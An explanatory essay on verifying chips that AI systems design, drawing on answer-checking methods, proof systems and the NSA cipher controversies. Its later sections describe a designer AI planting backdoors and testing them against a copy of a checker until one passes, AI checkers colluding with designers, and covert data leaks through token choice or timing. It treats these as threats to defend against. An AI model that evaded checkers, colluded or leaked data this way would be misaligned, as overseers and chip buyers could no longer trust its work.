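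David Wheeler published a countermeasure in 2005, called diverse double-compiling, and developed it further in a 2009 dissertation. It uses a second compiler from a different source. To test a suspect compiler A with a second compiler T, an engineer takes these steps:

1. Compile A's source with A itself, and confirm that this reproduces A exactly.
2. Compile A's source with T. The result, A1, will have different machine code from A but should behave as A's source requires.
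3. Compile A's source with A1 to get A2.
4. Compare A2 with A, bit by bit.

If A has no backdoor, A and A1 do the same job, so they should translate the same source into identical machine code. If A contains Thompson's backdoor, T should not insert it into A1, so A2 will be clean and will not match A. T can have faults and even backdoors of its own, as long as they don't affect this compilation. Wheeler applied the method to GCC, a widely used compiler, and showed that it could detect a backdoor of this kind in a Lisp compiler.

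A match shows that the compiler corresponds to its source, so a backdoor written openly in the source would still pass. To use the method on circuits, engineers would also have to compare the results with an equivalence check instead of bit by bit, because two uncompromised synthesis programs will usually produce different arrangements of gates from the same RTL.

A second, independent tool may also become harder to find if AI systems write most of the tools. Hickey had three different agents build the three checkers for his hardware, and the checkers disagreed twice. But all of his agents were Claude models. If someone had trained those models to plant a backdoor, all three checkers might have missed it.

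## Can a chip be used without being trusted?

A company can use a chip it doesn't trust for some kinds of work, if a device it does trust checks the chip's answers. The company then needs to know only whether each answer is right, not whether the design is free of faults and backdoors. Checking answers also handles rare triggers better than testing does, because the checker examines the answer that a backdoor changes.

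The check has to take much less computation than the original calculation. A chip that runs models twice as fast saves nothing if a slower, trusted chip has to repeat all its work. Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of an inference chip's work, is far easier to check than to do.

### Freivalds' test

Rūsiņš Freivalds published a quick way to check a matrix product in 1977. Suppose a chip multiplies two matrices, A and B, each with n rows and n columns, and returns C. The usual method takes n³ multiplications. The checker works as follows:

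1. After the chip has returned C, the checker picks a random list r of n numbers, each 0 or 1.
2. It multiplies B by r and then A by the result, which gives A(Br).
3. It multiplies C by r.
4. If A(Br) and Cr differ, C is wrong. If they match, the checker can repeat the test with a new r.

Multiplying a matrix by a list takes n² multiplications, so each round takes 3n².

For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the chip returns 51 instead of 50. There are four possible choices of r:

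| r | Br | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Passes |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Passes |
| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Caught |
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Caught |

A wrong product of any size passes a round with probability of at most 1/2. Let D = C − AB, the matrix of errors. If C is wrong, D has an entry d that is not zero, in some column j. The matching entry of Dr is

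d × r_j + s

where s depends only on the other numbers in r. If s is 0, setting r_j to 1 exposes the error, and if s is not 0, setting r_j to 0 does. So whatever the other numbers are, at least one of the two values of r_j reveals that C is wrong.

After twenty rounds, the probability of accepting a wrong product is at most 1 in 2²⁰, which is less than one in a million. The twenty rounds take 60n² multiplications, or 60/n of the original work, which is about 1.5% for n = 4,096.

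These odds depend on the checker's random choice, not on the input, so they are the same for a fault that affects half of all products and for a backdoor with a 128-bit trigger. But the chip must not have access to r before it returns the product. Otherwise it could return a product that is wrong only in columns where r is 0, and the check would miss the errors.

The check can take longer than its operation count suggests. Ten rounds at n = 4,096 need only 0.7% as many operations as the multiplication, but *Kernel Contracts* (2026) reports that they took 5 to 14% as long on three processors. Modern chips multiply large matrices at close to full speed but spend much of their time waiting for memory when they multiply a matrix by a few lists. At n = 32,768, the check took about 0.5% as long as the multiplication. At n = 1,024, it took longer than the multiplication on two of the three processors.

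### What rounding does to the test

Freivalds' test assumes exact arithmetic. With floating-point numbers, rounding usually makes A(Br) and Cr differ slightly even if the chip has made no mistake, so the checker has to accept small differences. *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026), which concerns a similar check, explains that the tolerance can't be set so low that sound hardware triggers false alarms. Integer arithmetic has no such limit because it involves no rounding.

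One solution is to measure the rounding error first. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026) sets the tolerance at three times the difference measured for correct products on the same device. In its example, a corrupted product differed by 0.00201, above the tolerance of 0.000606.

The test misses smaller errors. *Kernel Contracts* changed one number in a product and ran 20 rounds of the test. The 20 rounds never caught errors of half the tolerance or less, caught 60 to 82% of errors at the tolerance, and caught all errors at least 1.5 times the tolerance.

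A backdoor could therefore keep its changes below the tolerance. One tiny change would rarely alter a model's answer, but many carefully chosen ones might. Tiny changes can also carry stolen data. Converting the model's numbers to integers removes the need for a tolerance but may make the model somewhat less accurate.

### Checking a neural network

*Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) applied Freivalds' test to neural networks. An untrusted graphics chip did the matrix products and similar steps. The checker ran in an enclave, a protected area of an Intel processor that isolates a program from the rest of the computer. The enclave checked the graphics chip's results and did the remaining computation itself, which was about 1.5% of the total for VGG-16, the image-recognition network from the hardware Trojan experiments.

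They converted the networks to integers, which lowered accuracy by less than 0.5%. They also picked the numbers in r from about a million values instead of two. A wrong product then has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing a round, so two rounds are enough where forty were needed before. For a network with 50 layers, the chance of accepting a wrong result was below 1 in 22 billion.

Slalom was 6 to 20 times as fast as running the whole network in the enclave. But the graphics chip alone was at least 50 times as fast as the enclave, so checking still cut the chip's speed by more than half. The enclave was limited to a single processor thread and 128 megabytes of protected memory. Tramèr and Boneh saw larger gains when they ran the checks on an ordinary processor without those limits.

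Another difficulty is that the basic test saves no work when a chip runs a language model for one customer at a time. To write each token, the chip multiplies a large n × n matrix of weights by a single list of numbers. That takes only n² multiplications, and the test needs at least as many. If the chip serves many customers at once, their lists form a matrix, and the test does save work.

For a single customer, the checker can do most of its calculation in advance because the weights, M, don't change. In Tramèr and Boneh's method, the checker chooses a secret random list s and calculates sM once. When the chip returns y as its answer for Mx, the checker compares s·y with (sM)·x. For n = 4,096, this takes 8,192 multiplications instead of 16.8 million. But Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Maverick* that the secret leaks over repeated use.

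Maverick needs no lasting secret. Before the chip is in use, anyone can encode M with an error-correcting code. When the chip returns y, the checker encodes y with the same code and compares a few random positions with the values computed from x and the encoded M. Checking a few numbers in y directly would usually miss one wrong number among thousands, but encoding spreads that error over many positions.

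The chip does almost no extra work. In tests, a laptop without a graphics chip checked Llama 4, a model with 400 billion parameters, at 7 to 15 tokens per second while also computing every step except the matrix products. Converting the models to integers barely changed how well they predicted text.

Merbaum and colleagues designed Maverick for customers who distrust a remote provider, but a company could use the same method on an older processor to check an unexplained chip. That processor would have to be far faster than a laptop to keep up with a chip that generates 60,000 tokens a second. The chip would also have to output every matrix product, not just the final answer.

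### A slow chip that checks a fast one

Many calculations have no quick check like Freivalds' test. For these, a chip can supply each answer with a proof that it did the calculation correctly. Unlike a proof about the design, such a proof covers only one run, but it also catches manufacturing faults and anything the factory added.

*Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald and colleagues, 2015) describes such a system, designed for buyers who distrust the factory. (An ASIC is a chip made for one application.) A fast chip from an advanced, untrusted factory does the calculation and produces the proof, and a slow chip from an older, trusted factory checks the proof. Siddharth Garg, one of the designers, told PACE Today that a chip might pass its tests and start misbehaving two years later, but that the checker would still be validating every output.

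The calculation must consist of layers of additions and multiplications. The checker starts at the output and works backwards:

1. The fast chip returns an answer, which is a claim about the last layer.
2. The checker asks random questions about that layer. The chip's replies reduce the claim to one about the layer before.
3. They repeat this for each layer until the claim is only about the inputs, which the checker already has.

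If the answer is wrong, the chip has to keep outputting false claims about earlier layers, because it has almost no chance of predicting the questions. The last false claim then does not match the inputs.

The checker's work during a run depends mainly on the number of layers and the size of the inputs and outputs, so it can be much less than the work of doing the whole calculation. The checker also needs data that trusted equipment has prepared in advance, which the operator receives on a hard drive.

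In earlier systems, producing the proof took at least 100,000 times as much computation as the original task. Wahby and colleagues reduced this overhead and relied on the difference in energy efficiency between the two factories' chips to offset the rest. By their figures, a multiplication on a chip with 350-nanometre features uses about 1,000 times as much energy as one on a chip with 45-nanometre features.

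Even so, their system, Zebra, beats doing the whole calculation on the slow trusted chip only if the untrusted factory's technology is more than a decade ahead and the task involves tens of thousands of operations that suit the method. Zebra did two to three times better on large cases of a calculation common in signal processing, and about twice as well on one from cryptography. It still needed orders of magnitude more resources than running the fast chip unchecked. These results come from simulations and a cost model, since the team did not manufacture the chips.

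Zebra would not help a company that is considering an inference chip twice as fast as the one it already trusts, because a twofold speedup is far too small to offset the extra computation the proofs require. Wahby and colleagues say that a buyer who trusts a modern processor should probably just use it.

### What does it cost to prove a language model's answer?

Proofs now take much less computing than they did then, but still many times more than the inference. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a system that proves a model wrote an entire reply to a given prompt. The proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the inference. For 4,096 tokens, it costs about 6.4 cents in rented computing, and one processor core can check it in 19 to 56 seconds, depending on the model.

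*zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, addresses the risk that a provider secretly uses a smaller model to save money. The table compares their system with Sable, Anthropic's FlashProve and one other.

| System | Model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Up to 13 billion parameters | Under 15 minutes per inference |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | About 22 seconds on a CPU |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4, 400 billion parameters | 58.8 seconds for one token after a 1,024-token prompt |
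| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |

The zkLLM and zkGPT figures come from Solberg, and the FlashProve figure from Merbaum and colleagues, all of whom have their own systems to promote. The times are also not directly comparable, partly because FlashProve hides the model's weights from whoever checks the proof and Sable does not.

Solberg also had to replace the model's floating-point arithmetic with exact integer arithmetic. The integer version of Qwen2.5 gave the same most likely next token as the original at only 86% of positions. In two newer models, the change lowered scores on two standard benchmarks by at most 1.7 percentage points.

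Such proofs are most useful to a customer who has neither the weights nor any trusted hardware. A company that has both can rerun the request on a trusted chip, which takes far less than 41 times the work of the original run.

### Recomputing a random sample

If rerunning every request costs too much, a company can rerun a random sample on other hardware. Suppose it reruns a fraction f of the outputs, and b of them are corrupted. The probability that the sample misses every corrupted output is

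(1 − f)^b

If the company reruns a 1% sample of its work on trusted chips, it has about a 95% chance of catching at least one of 300 corrupted outputs (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If only one output is corrupted, the chance of catching it is 1%. If the trusted chips are half as fast as the new ones, the company needs about 2% more chips to do the reruns.

Rerunning 1% of requests is a good tradeoff for catching accidental errors. If a faulty multiplier spoiled one answer in 10,000, a service with 100 million requests a day would find about 100 spoiled answers in its sample on the first day. But a backdoor could do its damage by approving a single fraudulent payment, which the sample would have a 99% chance of missing. The company should therefore rerun every request whose answer could do serious or irreversible harm before acting on the answer, and sample the rest.

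The chip must not be able to identify which requests the company will check, or it could behave correctly only on those. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) describes a method that addresses this problem for proofs. It splits a single calculation into pieces, makes the prover commit to the values that pass between them, and only then selects which pieces to prove.

One test of partial proofs used Llama 2, a model with 70 billion parameters, split into 163 pieces. Each audit proved the first and last pieces and three of the other 161, picked at random. Even this partial proof took 21 minutes. If one of the 161 pieces is wrong, an audit has a 3/161 chance (about 1.9%) of including it, so catching the fault with 95% probability would take 160 independent audits.

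Lim and Yong also show how a dishonest prover who can predict the sample could cheat. It could prepare a false calculation, see which pieces the sample would cover, and try again until the sample missed the false piece. On GPT-2, each attempt took only 12.5 milliseconds. They prevent this by using a random number that nobody knows until the prover has committed to a calculation.

Rounding complicates reruns too, because a tiny difference between two properly working chips can change one token and therefore everything after it. The trusted chip can avoid this by reading the first chip's answer and calculating how likely each token was, instead of writing a new answer. It also needs a record of the random numbers the first chip used to choose tokens. *TAO* (2025) works out separate rounding limits for each operation, so a checker knows how much two devices may legitimately differ.

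### Would two independent designs be safer?

A rerun on a second chip reveals a fault only if the second chip doesn't share it. Buyers who distrust factories can order chips from two of them, run both and have a trusted processor step in when the outputs differ. Wahby and colleagues point out that this fails if the two collude, which is a real possibility because so few factories can make advanced chips.

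Designs that nobody has tampered with can also fail together. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which people independently wrote programs from the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their failures had been unrelated. One likely reason is that some inputs are difficult for everybody.

Even a small overlap between two designs' failures makes them much more likely to fail together. Suppose each design fails on one input in a million. If the failures were unrelated, both would fail together on one input in a trillion. If 1% of each design's failures were shared, they would fail together on one input in 100 million, which is 10,000 times as often. Comparing the outputs would still expose a shared failure if the two wrong answers differed, but designs that share a misreading of the specification will probably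 give the same wrong answer.

Two AI systems may have more in common than two human programmers because they may have learned from much of the same public code, including any poisoned examples in it. Two copies of the same model could insert the same backdoor. An older chip designed by people is usually a better check on an unexplained one. It will be slower, but that matters less if it reruns only a sample of the work.

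### Limiting the designer's choice

A specification usually allows a huge number of designs, and a malicious designer can choose one that hides a backdoor. One proposal for using an untrusted optimiser is for the buyer to add random restrictions until only a few acceptable designs remain. If backdoors are rare among the acceptable designs, the few that remain probably won't contain one.

Suppose a million designs meet the specification and the speed target, and ten of them contain a backdoor. A malicious designer who can choose freely will deliver one of the ten. But suppose the buyer runs each design file through a hash function, which turns it into a number that looks random, and accepts only designs whose number ends in five particular digits. About ten of the million designs will qualify, and the chance that any of those has a backdoor is about 1 in 10,000.

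This calculation is optimistic for circuits. Renaming a wire gives the file a new number, so the designer could keep making trivial changes to a backdoored design until it qualified. To prevent this, the buyer would first have to convert every design into a standard form. Backdoored designs also may not be rare. If a circuit has room to check for a 64-bit trigger, there are 2⁶⁴ versions with different triggers, and they could easily outnumber the clean designs. An honest designer would also need to find about 100,000 acceptable designs for each one that qualified, which is impractical if each takes days.

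The proposal is more promising for backdoors that depend on an unlikely coincidence. For example, an AI system might write a correct program that becomes harmful only because of an obscure fault in one compiler. Very few correct programs would have that effect, so rewriting the program in a random but equivalent way would probably break the backdoor, even if the buyer never found it. The buyer could do this with trusted software, perhaps by storing values in different registers.

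### Keeping secrets in

Freivalds' test, proofs of execution and reruns all protect integrity. Confidentiality needs isolation and limits on what the chip can send out.

Wahby and colleagues assume that the untrusted chip can communicate only with its checker. They note that this isolation may require separate power supplies and shielding against electromagnetic leaks. An isolated inference chip would have no network connection of its own, and a trusted processor would carry all data in and out. The operator would also need a way to switch the chip off and spare hardware to replace it, because checking cannot ensure that a chip responds.

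An isolated chip must still send out its answers, and it could use them to leak data. A chip that writes 60,000 tokens a second sends out roughly 240 kilobytes of text in that time. If nobody checked the text, the chip could replace it with stolen data and send out a 60-gigabyte model in about three days. Even if it hid only one bit in each token, it could send out an encryption key in a fraction of a second.

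Exact arithmetic can close this channel. In Solberg's system, the prompt, the weights and a random seed determine every token, so only one answer is acceptable and the chip cannot hide a message in it. This works only if the chip does not choose the seed and the checker verifies each answer before releasing it. If the company checks only 1% of answers, the chip can still hide data in the other 99%, though each attempt risks discovery.

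The timing of an answer can also carry data. A chip that delayed each token by one of 16 slightly different amounts could send four bits per token without changing a word. The trusted processor can prevent this by releasing tokens on a fixed schedule, which has to be slow enough that the chip never misses it. This loses some of the speed the company wanted the chip for.

Sable's proofs may also leak a model's secret weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal them. Sable is therefore suitable only for models whose weights are already public, or for an auditor who is allowed to see them.

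A company can also hide prompts from the chip. The trusted processor can add a random list r to the real list x and send the chip the total. The chip returns M(x + r), which equals Mx + Mr, and the processor subtracts Mr, which it calculated in advance, to get Mx. The chip receives only numbers that look random, so it has nothing useful to leak, and a trigger in the prompt doesn't reach it intact.

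Masking slows the system down. With masking, Slalom was 4 to 11 times as fast as the enclave, compared with 6 to 20 times without it. The trusted processor also has to exchange data with the chip for every matrix product. In Maverick's tests with a 72-billion-parameter model, the trusted side spent 19 to 27 milliseconds on each token, not counting the time to prepare the masks.

Neither Slalom nor Maverick hides the weights, which the chip needs for its multiplications. Merbaum and colleagues describe another system, MOSAIC, that hides both the prompts and the weights, but it adds noise to the outputs and does not check whether the chip's results are right.

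## Can checking be relied on when the designer knows more than the checker?

Checking a chip's answers does little to protect the secrets inside it, so a company that runs private data through an unexplained chip still has to judge the design. The AI system that wrote the design may know more about circuits than anyone inspecting it. Cryptographers have had a similar problem with the US National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the government's communications and tries to break those of other countries. In three well-known cases, outsiders could read the whole design and measure its speed, but the NSA knew more about how to attack it.

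### DES and its unexplained tables

IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher, around 1974 with advice from the NSA. The US government adopted it in 1977 for unclassified data, and banks came to depend on it. DES encrypts 64 bits at a time in 16 rounds, with a 56-bit key. In every round, eight lookup tables called S-boxes each replace six bits with four. Every other step is linear, and a cipher made only of linear steps is trivial to break, so the security of DES depends on these tables.

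The government published the tables, called S-boxes, but not the reasons for their design. *Data Encryption Standard*, a later history by the US standards agency NIST, reports that the NSA recommended that IBM make several changes. Walter Tuchman, who led the design, said he had changed the S-boxes to meet a security requirement he had not known about before. Some critics suspected a trapdoor that would let the NSA read people's messages. A workshop report from the National Bureau of Standards, as NIST was then called, records a consensus that DES was completely specified for anyone who wanted to build it. Participants still questioned whether a standard should rest on classified criteria.

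The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) concluded that the NSA had not tampered with the design of DES and had only "indirectly assisted" with the S-boxes, a smaller role than NIST's history suggests. The full study was classified, so outsiders had to take the summary's conclusion on trust too.

Academics eventually discovered what the tables were for. Biham and Shamir, in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, describe an attack that encrypts pairs of messages with a known difference and follows that difference from round to round. The key drops out of the calculation:

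(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

The operation ⊕ compares two strings of bits and gives a 1 wherever they differ. Combining both strings with the same key k leaves their difference unchanged, so an attacker can know the difference between two inputs to an S-box without knowing k. If that input difference often produces one particular output difference, the attacker can predict the differences in later rounds and eventually work out the key.

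For any input difference, an S-box has 32 pairs of inputs and 16 possible output differences, so an even spread would give two pairs to each. In DES, no output difference gets more than eight, so the attacker's chance of predicting the difference through one S-box is at most 8/32, or 1/4. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, revealed that the team had set the limit of eight on purpose. Through 20 S-boxes, the chance is at most (1/4)²⁰, about one in a trillion, if the S-boxes act independently. The attacker would have to choose about 160 trillion messages and get the victim's machine to encrypt them all.

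*The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) explains that IBM's team knew about this attack by 1974. After discussions with the NSA, they kept the design criteria secret because publishing them would have revealed a technique that works against many ciphers. The S-boxes hold only 256 bytes of data, yet outside researchers took about 15 years to publish the attack that explained them.

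De Meyer and Vaudenay note in *DES S-box Generator* that IBM's method for generating the tables is still unknown. Resistance to one attack doesn't rule out weakness to another, secret attack. The best evidence against a trapdoor is that cryptographers studied DES for decades without finding one.

DES did have a serious weakness, but anyone could see it. A 56-bit key has only about 7 × 10¹⁶ possible values, and the NSA had persuaded IBM that this was enough. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reports that most experts at a 1976 workshop thought a machine to try every key would cost $10 million to $12 million, take 2 to 10 years to build and then take 6 months to 10 years to run the search. In 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built one for about $130,000 that found a key in 4.5 days on average. Critics could predict this by counting the keys and forecasting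 the price of computing, but to judge the S-boxes they needed a theory that they didn't yet have.

### Dual EC and its possible master key

In 2006, NIST standardised Dual EC DRBG, a method of generating random-looking numbers. Programs use such numbers as encryption keys, so anyone who can predict them can read the encrypted messages. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) traces the method to the NSA.

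The generator uses two published points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, which is a set of points with a rule for adding them. Adding P to itself s times gives the point sP. This is easy to compute, but nobody can feasibly work back from sP to s. The generator starts with a secret number s and repeats these steps:

1. It computes sQ and outputs the x-coordinate of that point, without the first 16 bits.
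2. It computes sP, and the x-coordinate of that point becomes the new s.

An attacker who sees an output can try all 65,536 values of the missing bits to recover sQ. This should be useless, since it doesn't reveal s. But suppose whoever chose Q knows a number d for which P = dQ. Then they can calculate

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

which gives them the new secret number and every output that follows.

Two Microsoft researchers, Shumow and Ferguson, announced this in 2007 in *On the Possibility of a Back Door*. They replaced Q with a point whose d they knew, and in every experiment 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the secret number. They did not accuse NIST of planting a backdoor. A suitable d exists for every possible Q, so the danger depends on whether anyone knows it. No test of the generator could show whether anyone does, because a version with a Q whose d nobody knew would run at the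 same speed and pass or fail the same statistical tests.

Dual EC was thousands of times slower than the alternatives, and the numbers it generated were slightly biased. Schneier wrote in *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* that the weakness Shumow and Ferguson found "can only be described as a backdoor".

In October 2004, John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, asked where Q came from. According to emails that Bernstein and colleagues reproduce, another participant replied that Q was in essence a public key for some random private key. That private key is what an attacker would need. The participant also said that the NSA had rejected a safer way of choosing Q and had told him not to discuss it publicly. NIST later published instructions for choosing new points, but products that used new points could not get federal security certification.

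By the end of 2007, most cryptographers no longer considered Dual EC viable. Yet dozens of commercial software libraries offered it, and the security company RSA made it the default in one of its products. In September 2013, the New York Times reported that leaked NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. That December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default. NIST advised people to stop using Dual EC and removed it from its recommendations in 2014.

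Bernstein and colleagues also describe attacks on real software. For these, they and other researchers replaced the original points with ones whose d they knew. A 16-processor cluster broke an encrypted connection in under three seconds when the connection used one RSA library, and in about an hour when it used another. Nobody outside the NSA has publicly produced the d for the original points. A retired NSA official said in 2014 that the agency wanted Dual EC for its own use and expected nobody else to choose anything so slow. The case against the NSA therefore rests mainly on leaked documents and emails, though mathematicians had shown what to look for.

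Someone else later exploited the same weakness. In December 2015, Juniper Networks announced that it had found unauthorised code in the operating system of its firewalls. Juniper had been using Dual EC with its own Q, which an intruder had replaced in 2012. Anyone who knew the d matching the new Q could have decrypted private traffic passing through the firewalls. The intruder made this possible by changing a constant, without adding any suspicious logic.

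Shumow and Ferguson had suggested either picking a new random Q for each copy of the generator or leaving out about half of each output. With 128 bits missing instead of 16, an attacker would need up to 2¹²⁸ guesses. Both repairs work whether or not anyone knows d, so nobody has to determine what the designer intended. A chip buyer could similarly insist on replacing any arbitrary constant in an AI-written design with one from a public procedure. But this would protect only a small part of the design, because most of a fast circuit's structure isn't arbitrary and changing it would make the circuit slower.

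### Simon and Speck

In 2013, the NSA published Simon and Speck, two families of ciphers for small, cheap devices. The NSA's *SIMON and SPECK Information Paper* reports that they ranked at or near the top in almost every performance comparison, and that more than 70 outside analyses support the agency's view that they are secure.

At first, the NSA did not explain how it had chosen the details, such as the number of rounds. Extra rounds make a cipher safer but slower. A 40-round cipher has a security margin of 25% if the best known attack breaks 30 rounds. In 2017, under pressure from experts at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the NSA released an explanation and claimed margins that averaged about 30% and never fell below 25%.

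ISO experts who opposed the ciphers recalculated the margins from the NSA's own figures. They got at most 18.2% for Speck, and between 12.5% and 27.8% for every version of Simon except the smallest. The figures they used included an NSA estimate that attackers could break up to 50% more rounds of Simon by combining many patterns. The NSA then changed that estimate to 25%, saying 50% had been a very cautious upper limit. Neither calculation showed a way to break the ciphers, but outsiders could not tell which was right because the NSA had not published the work behind its estimates.

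iTnews' *NSA backs down in encryption row*, a Reuters report, describes experts from countries including Germany, Japan and Israel who worried that the NSA was promoting the ciphers because it could break them. The NSA agreed to drop all but the strongest versions. ISO still declined in April 2018 to add the ciphers to its standard for lightweight cryptography, less than five years after the press reports about Dual EC.

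According to the NSA, a majority of countries voted for its ciphers Simon and Speck at all three ballots, but the proposal needed about 75%, and ISO documents state that the result is not a judgement on the ciphers' security. Schneier (2018), in *Two NSA Algorithms Rejected by the ISO*, doubted that they contained backdoors, though he compared studying the NSA's ciphers to "examining alien technology". The NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update* reports that ISO approved both ciphers for radio-frequency identification tags in November 2018. It is still an open question whether the NSA knows of an attack on them.

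Speed tests would have given the same results in all three cases, whatever the NSA knew or intended. Outsiders also had advantages that a chip buyer may lack. The designs were small enough to describe in a few pages, and academic cryptographers gradually caught up with the NSA. A chip may have billions of gates, and an AI system that keeps improving could get further ahead of the people who check its work.

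### Is evaluating work easier than producing it?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, argued in 2022 that people could not safely rely on checking a superhuman AI's work. He is concerned with tasks powerful enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. He argued that no plan people already know how to carry out would achieve this, so the AI would have to use facts about the world that people don't know. People then could not work out all the plan's effects from their own knowledge. If they could, the AI would be weaker than they are in that field. An AI with hidden aims could also choose its outputs to mislead the people checking them.

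He illustrates this with an air conditioner. Someone in the thirteenth century could study a complete and accurate design and still not see why cold air would come out, because the machine relies on physics that nobody knew then. The S-boxes are a real example of the same problem. Cryptographers had every entry in the tables, but only a small group knew the attack that explained them.

Yudkowsky accepts that a superintelligence might be unable to beat a person in a very simple setting, such as noughts and crosses. A small multiplier is similarly simple, because arithmetic determines every correct output. Designing a faster chip is also very far from the kind of task he has in mind, so a successful check on one would not refute his argument.

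Paul Christiano, who co-wrote ARC's paper on backdoors, disagrees with Yudkowsky and holds that evaluating work is usually much easier than producing it. A mathematician can follow a proof that she could not have found, and a buyer can tell that a chair is comfortable without knowing how to make one. His claim is about relative difficulty, so it can be true even if evaluators miss many flaws. Someone who distrusts a chair would find it easier to look for its faults than to build a better one.

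On this view, people can also use AI systems to help with the evaluation. They can divide a large question into smaller ones and give each to an AI system. They can also use AI systems slightly more capable than themselves to help make the next generation trustworthy. If the first generation is trustworthy, the next is more likely to be trustworthy than if people had worked alone. In chip design, one AI system could look for flaws in a circuit designed by a somewhat better one, and people would check the flaws it reported.

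John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, thinks the claim that checking is easier than solving relies too much on problems that are unusually easy to check. Computer scientists often support it with examples from NP, a class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Those examples are little evidence that checking is easier for problems outside the class. Someone choosing a fridge, for instance, can't even write down a precise test for which one will be best for them in the long run.

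His other evidence comes from shopping. He believes most ordinary products have flaws that buyers would pay to remove if they knew about them. A badly placed screen makes someone bend their neck slightly, and they feel sore hours later without knowing why. A portable air conditioner with one hose blows cold air into the room, but it also pushes indoor air outside, so warm air leaks in to replace it. The buyer feels the cold air and may never notice the leak. Because buyers don't know what to look for, manufacturers have little reason to fix such flaws.

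Critics reply that this shows only that checking is imperfect, which Christiano never denied. Wentworth's best answer is that his argument holds even if most properties are easy to check. If safety requires a property that people cannot check, they can't safely delegate the work, however easily they can check everything else.

One participant in the same debate pointed out that software companies manage careless and even malicious programmers through testing and review, and can fire anyone they catch. He believed that good engineers would find most of the entries in the Underhanded C Contest, in which people write innocent-looking programs with a harmful hidden function. Another participant looked at the 2008 winners and could not tell what was going on in them. Neither had experimental evidence. Firing people who get caught works best when each act does limited damage, but a backdoor in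 a chip design goes into every copy of the chip.

### Checking for speed and checking for backdoors

A buyer can confirm that a chip is twice as fast by timing it on their own models. Showing that the chip has no backdoor requires a different kind of evidence, but people often treat a verified speed as a reason to trust the whole design.

A single input that triggers a backdoor may be enough to demonstrate it, but proving that no backdoor exists means showing that no possible input triggers one. Some circuits, such as ordinary adders, have short proofs of correctness, but nobody knows how to produce a short proof for every correct circuit, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. So even in exact logic, where Christiano's claim is strongest, proving that a fault is absent can be much harder than demonstrating one.

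The designer's greater knowledge also matters more for some claims than for others:

| Claim about the chip | What would settle it | Does the designer's greater knowledge matter? |
|---|---|---|
| It runs the buyer's models twice as fast | Timing it on those models | Very little |
| Its multiplier is correct | A proof that a simple program can check | Very little, if the buyer understands what it proves |
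| Its control logic has no hidden function | A complete specification and a proof that the circuit does nothing else | Yes, because the designer may know of a gap in the specification |
| It does not leak secrets | A list of every way that data could get out, and a check of each | A great deal, because the designer may know a way that is not on the list |

A good speed result is also no evidence against a backdoor if a backdoored chip would be just as fast. Suppose a buyer puts the chance that a design contains a backdoor at 1 in 1,000. If clean and backdoored designs are equally likely to pass the speed test, a pass should leave that estimate unchanged. A record-breaking result might even raise it slightly, because it shows that the designer knows something other engineers don't, and that knowledge could also help to hide a backdoor.

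### Can AI checkers close the gap?

The best reason to use AI checkers is that they need not be as limited as people. They can read every line of a large design, try thousands of possible attacks and repeat the work after each change. An AI checker might also know the designer's methods, as the NSA knew about differential cryptanalysis in the 1970s. An outside company with such a checker would not have to wait for academics to rediscover those methods, which took 15 years in the case of differential cryptanalysis.

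AI checkers may share gaps in their knowledge. If each of ten checkers misses half of all backdoors and their misses are unrelated, only about one backdoor in 1,000 gets past all ten. But if 10% of backdoors exploit a gap that all ten share, at least those 10% will get through, and adding more checkers with the same gap won't catch them.

A malicious designer would look for those gaps. If it can try 1,000 backdoors against a copy of a checker that catches 99% of them, about ten will pass, and it can submit one of those. Even an honest designer can get a flawed design through if the company keeps sending rejected designs back until one passes. Yudkowsky similarly argues that training an AI against a detector of harmful thoughts partly removes those thoughts and partly teaches the AI to have ones that are harder to detect. The company should therefore keep its final checker away from the designer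 and limit the number of attempts.

The gradual approach, in which each trusted AI system checks a slightly more capable one, narrows the gap between checker and designer at each stage. But mistakes can accumulate. If trust in each new system is justified 95% of the time, and each depends on the one before, trust in the fifth is justified only about 77% of the time. Companies can do better if they find mistakes at each stage, for example by having people recheck part of the work.

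### Could a checker help the designer?

An AI checker might detect a backdoor and not report it. If the checker is a copy of the designer and the model has a hidden aim, the two copies may share that aim and could cooperate without agreeing to beforehand. They could also recognise each other's style of writing RTL.

Yudkowsky thinks that very capable systems could collude even if their aims differ. A designer could offer a checker a share of whatever it gained from a backdoor. They might not need to exchange messages if each could predict the other's behavior from its code. He excludes systems at about human level from this scenario. He also suggests a simpler version, in which the designer hides something in its design that benefits them both and that only a very capable checker would notice.

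Such a deal has practical obstacles, because the checker would have to believe that a backdoor in a chip would still work after manufacture, perhaps years later, and that the designer would keep its promise. The company can make collusion harder by using a checker from a different developer, hiding who wrote each design and rewarding the checker for every real fault it finds. An older, less capable checker is less likely to manage a secret agreement but also less likely to find a subtle backdoor.

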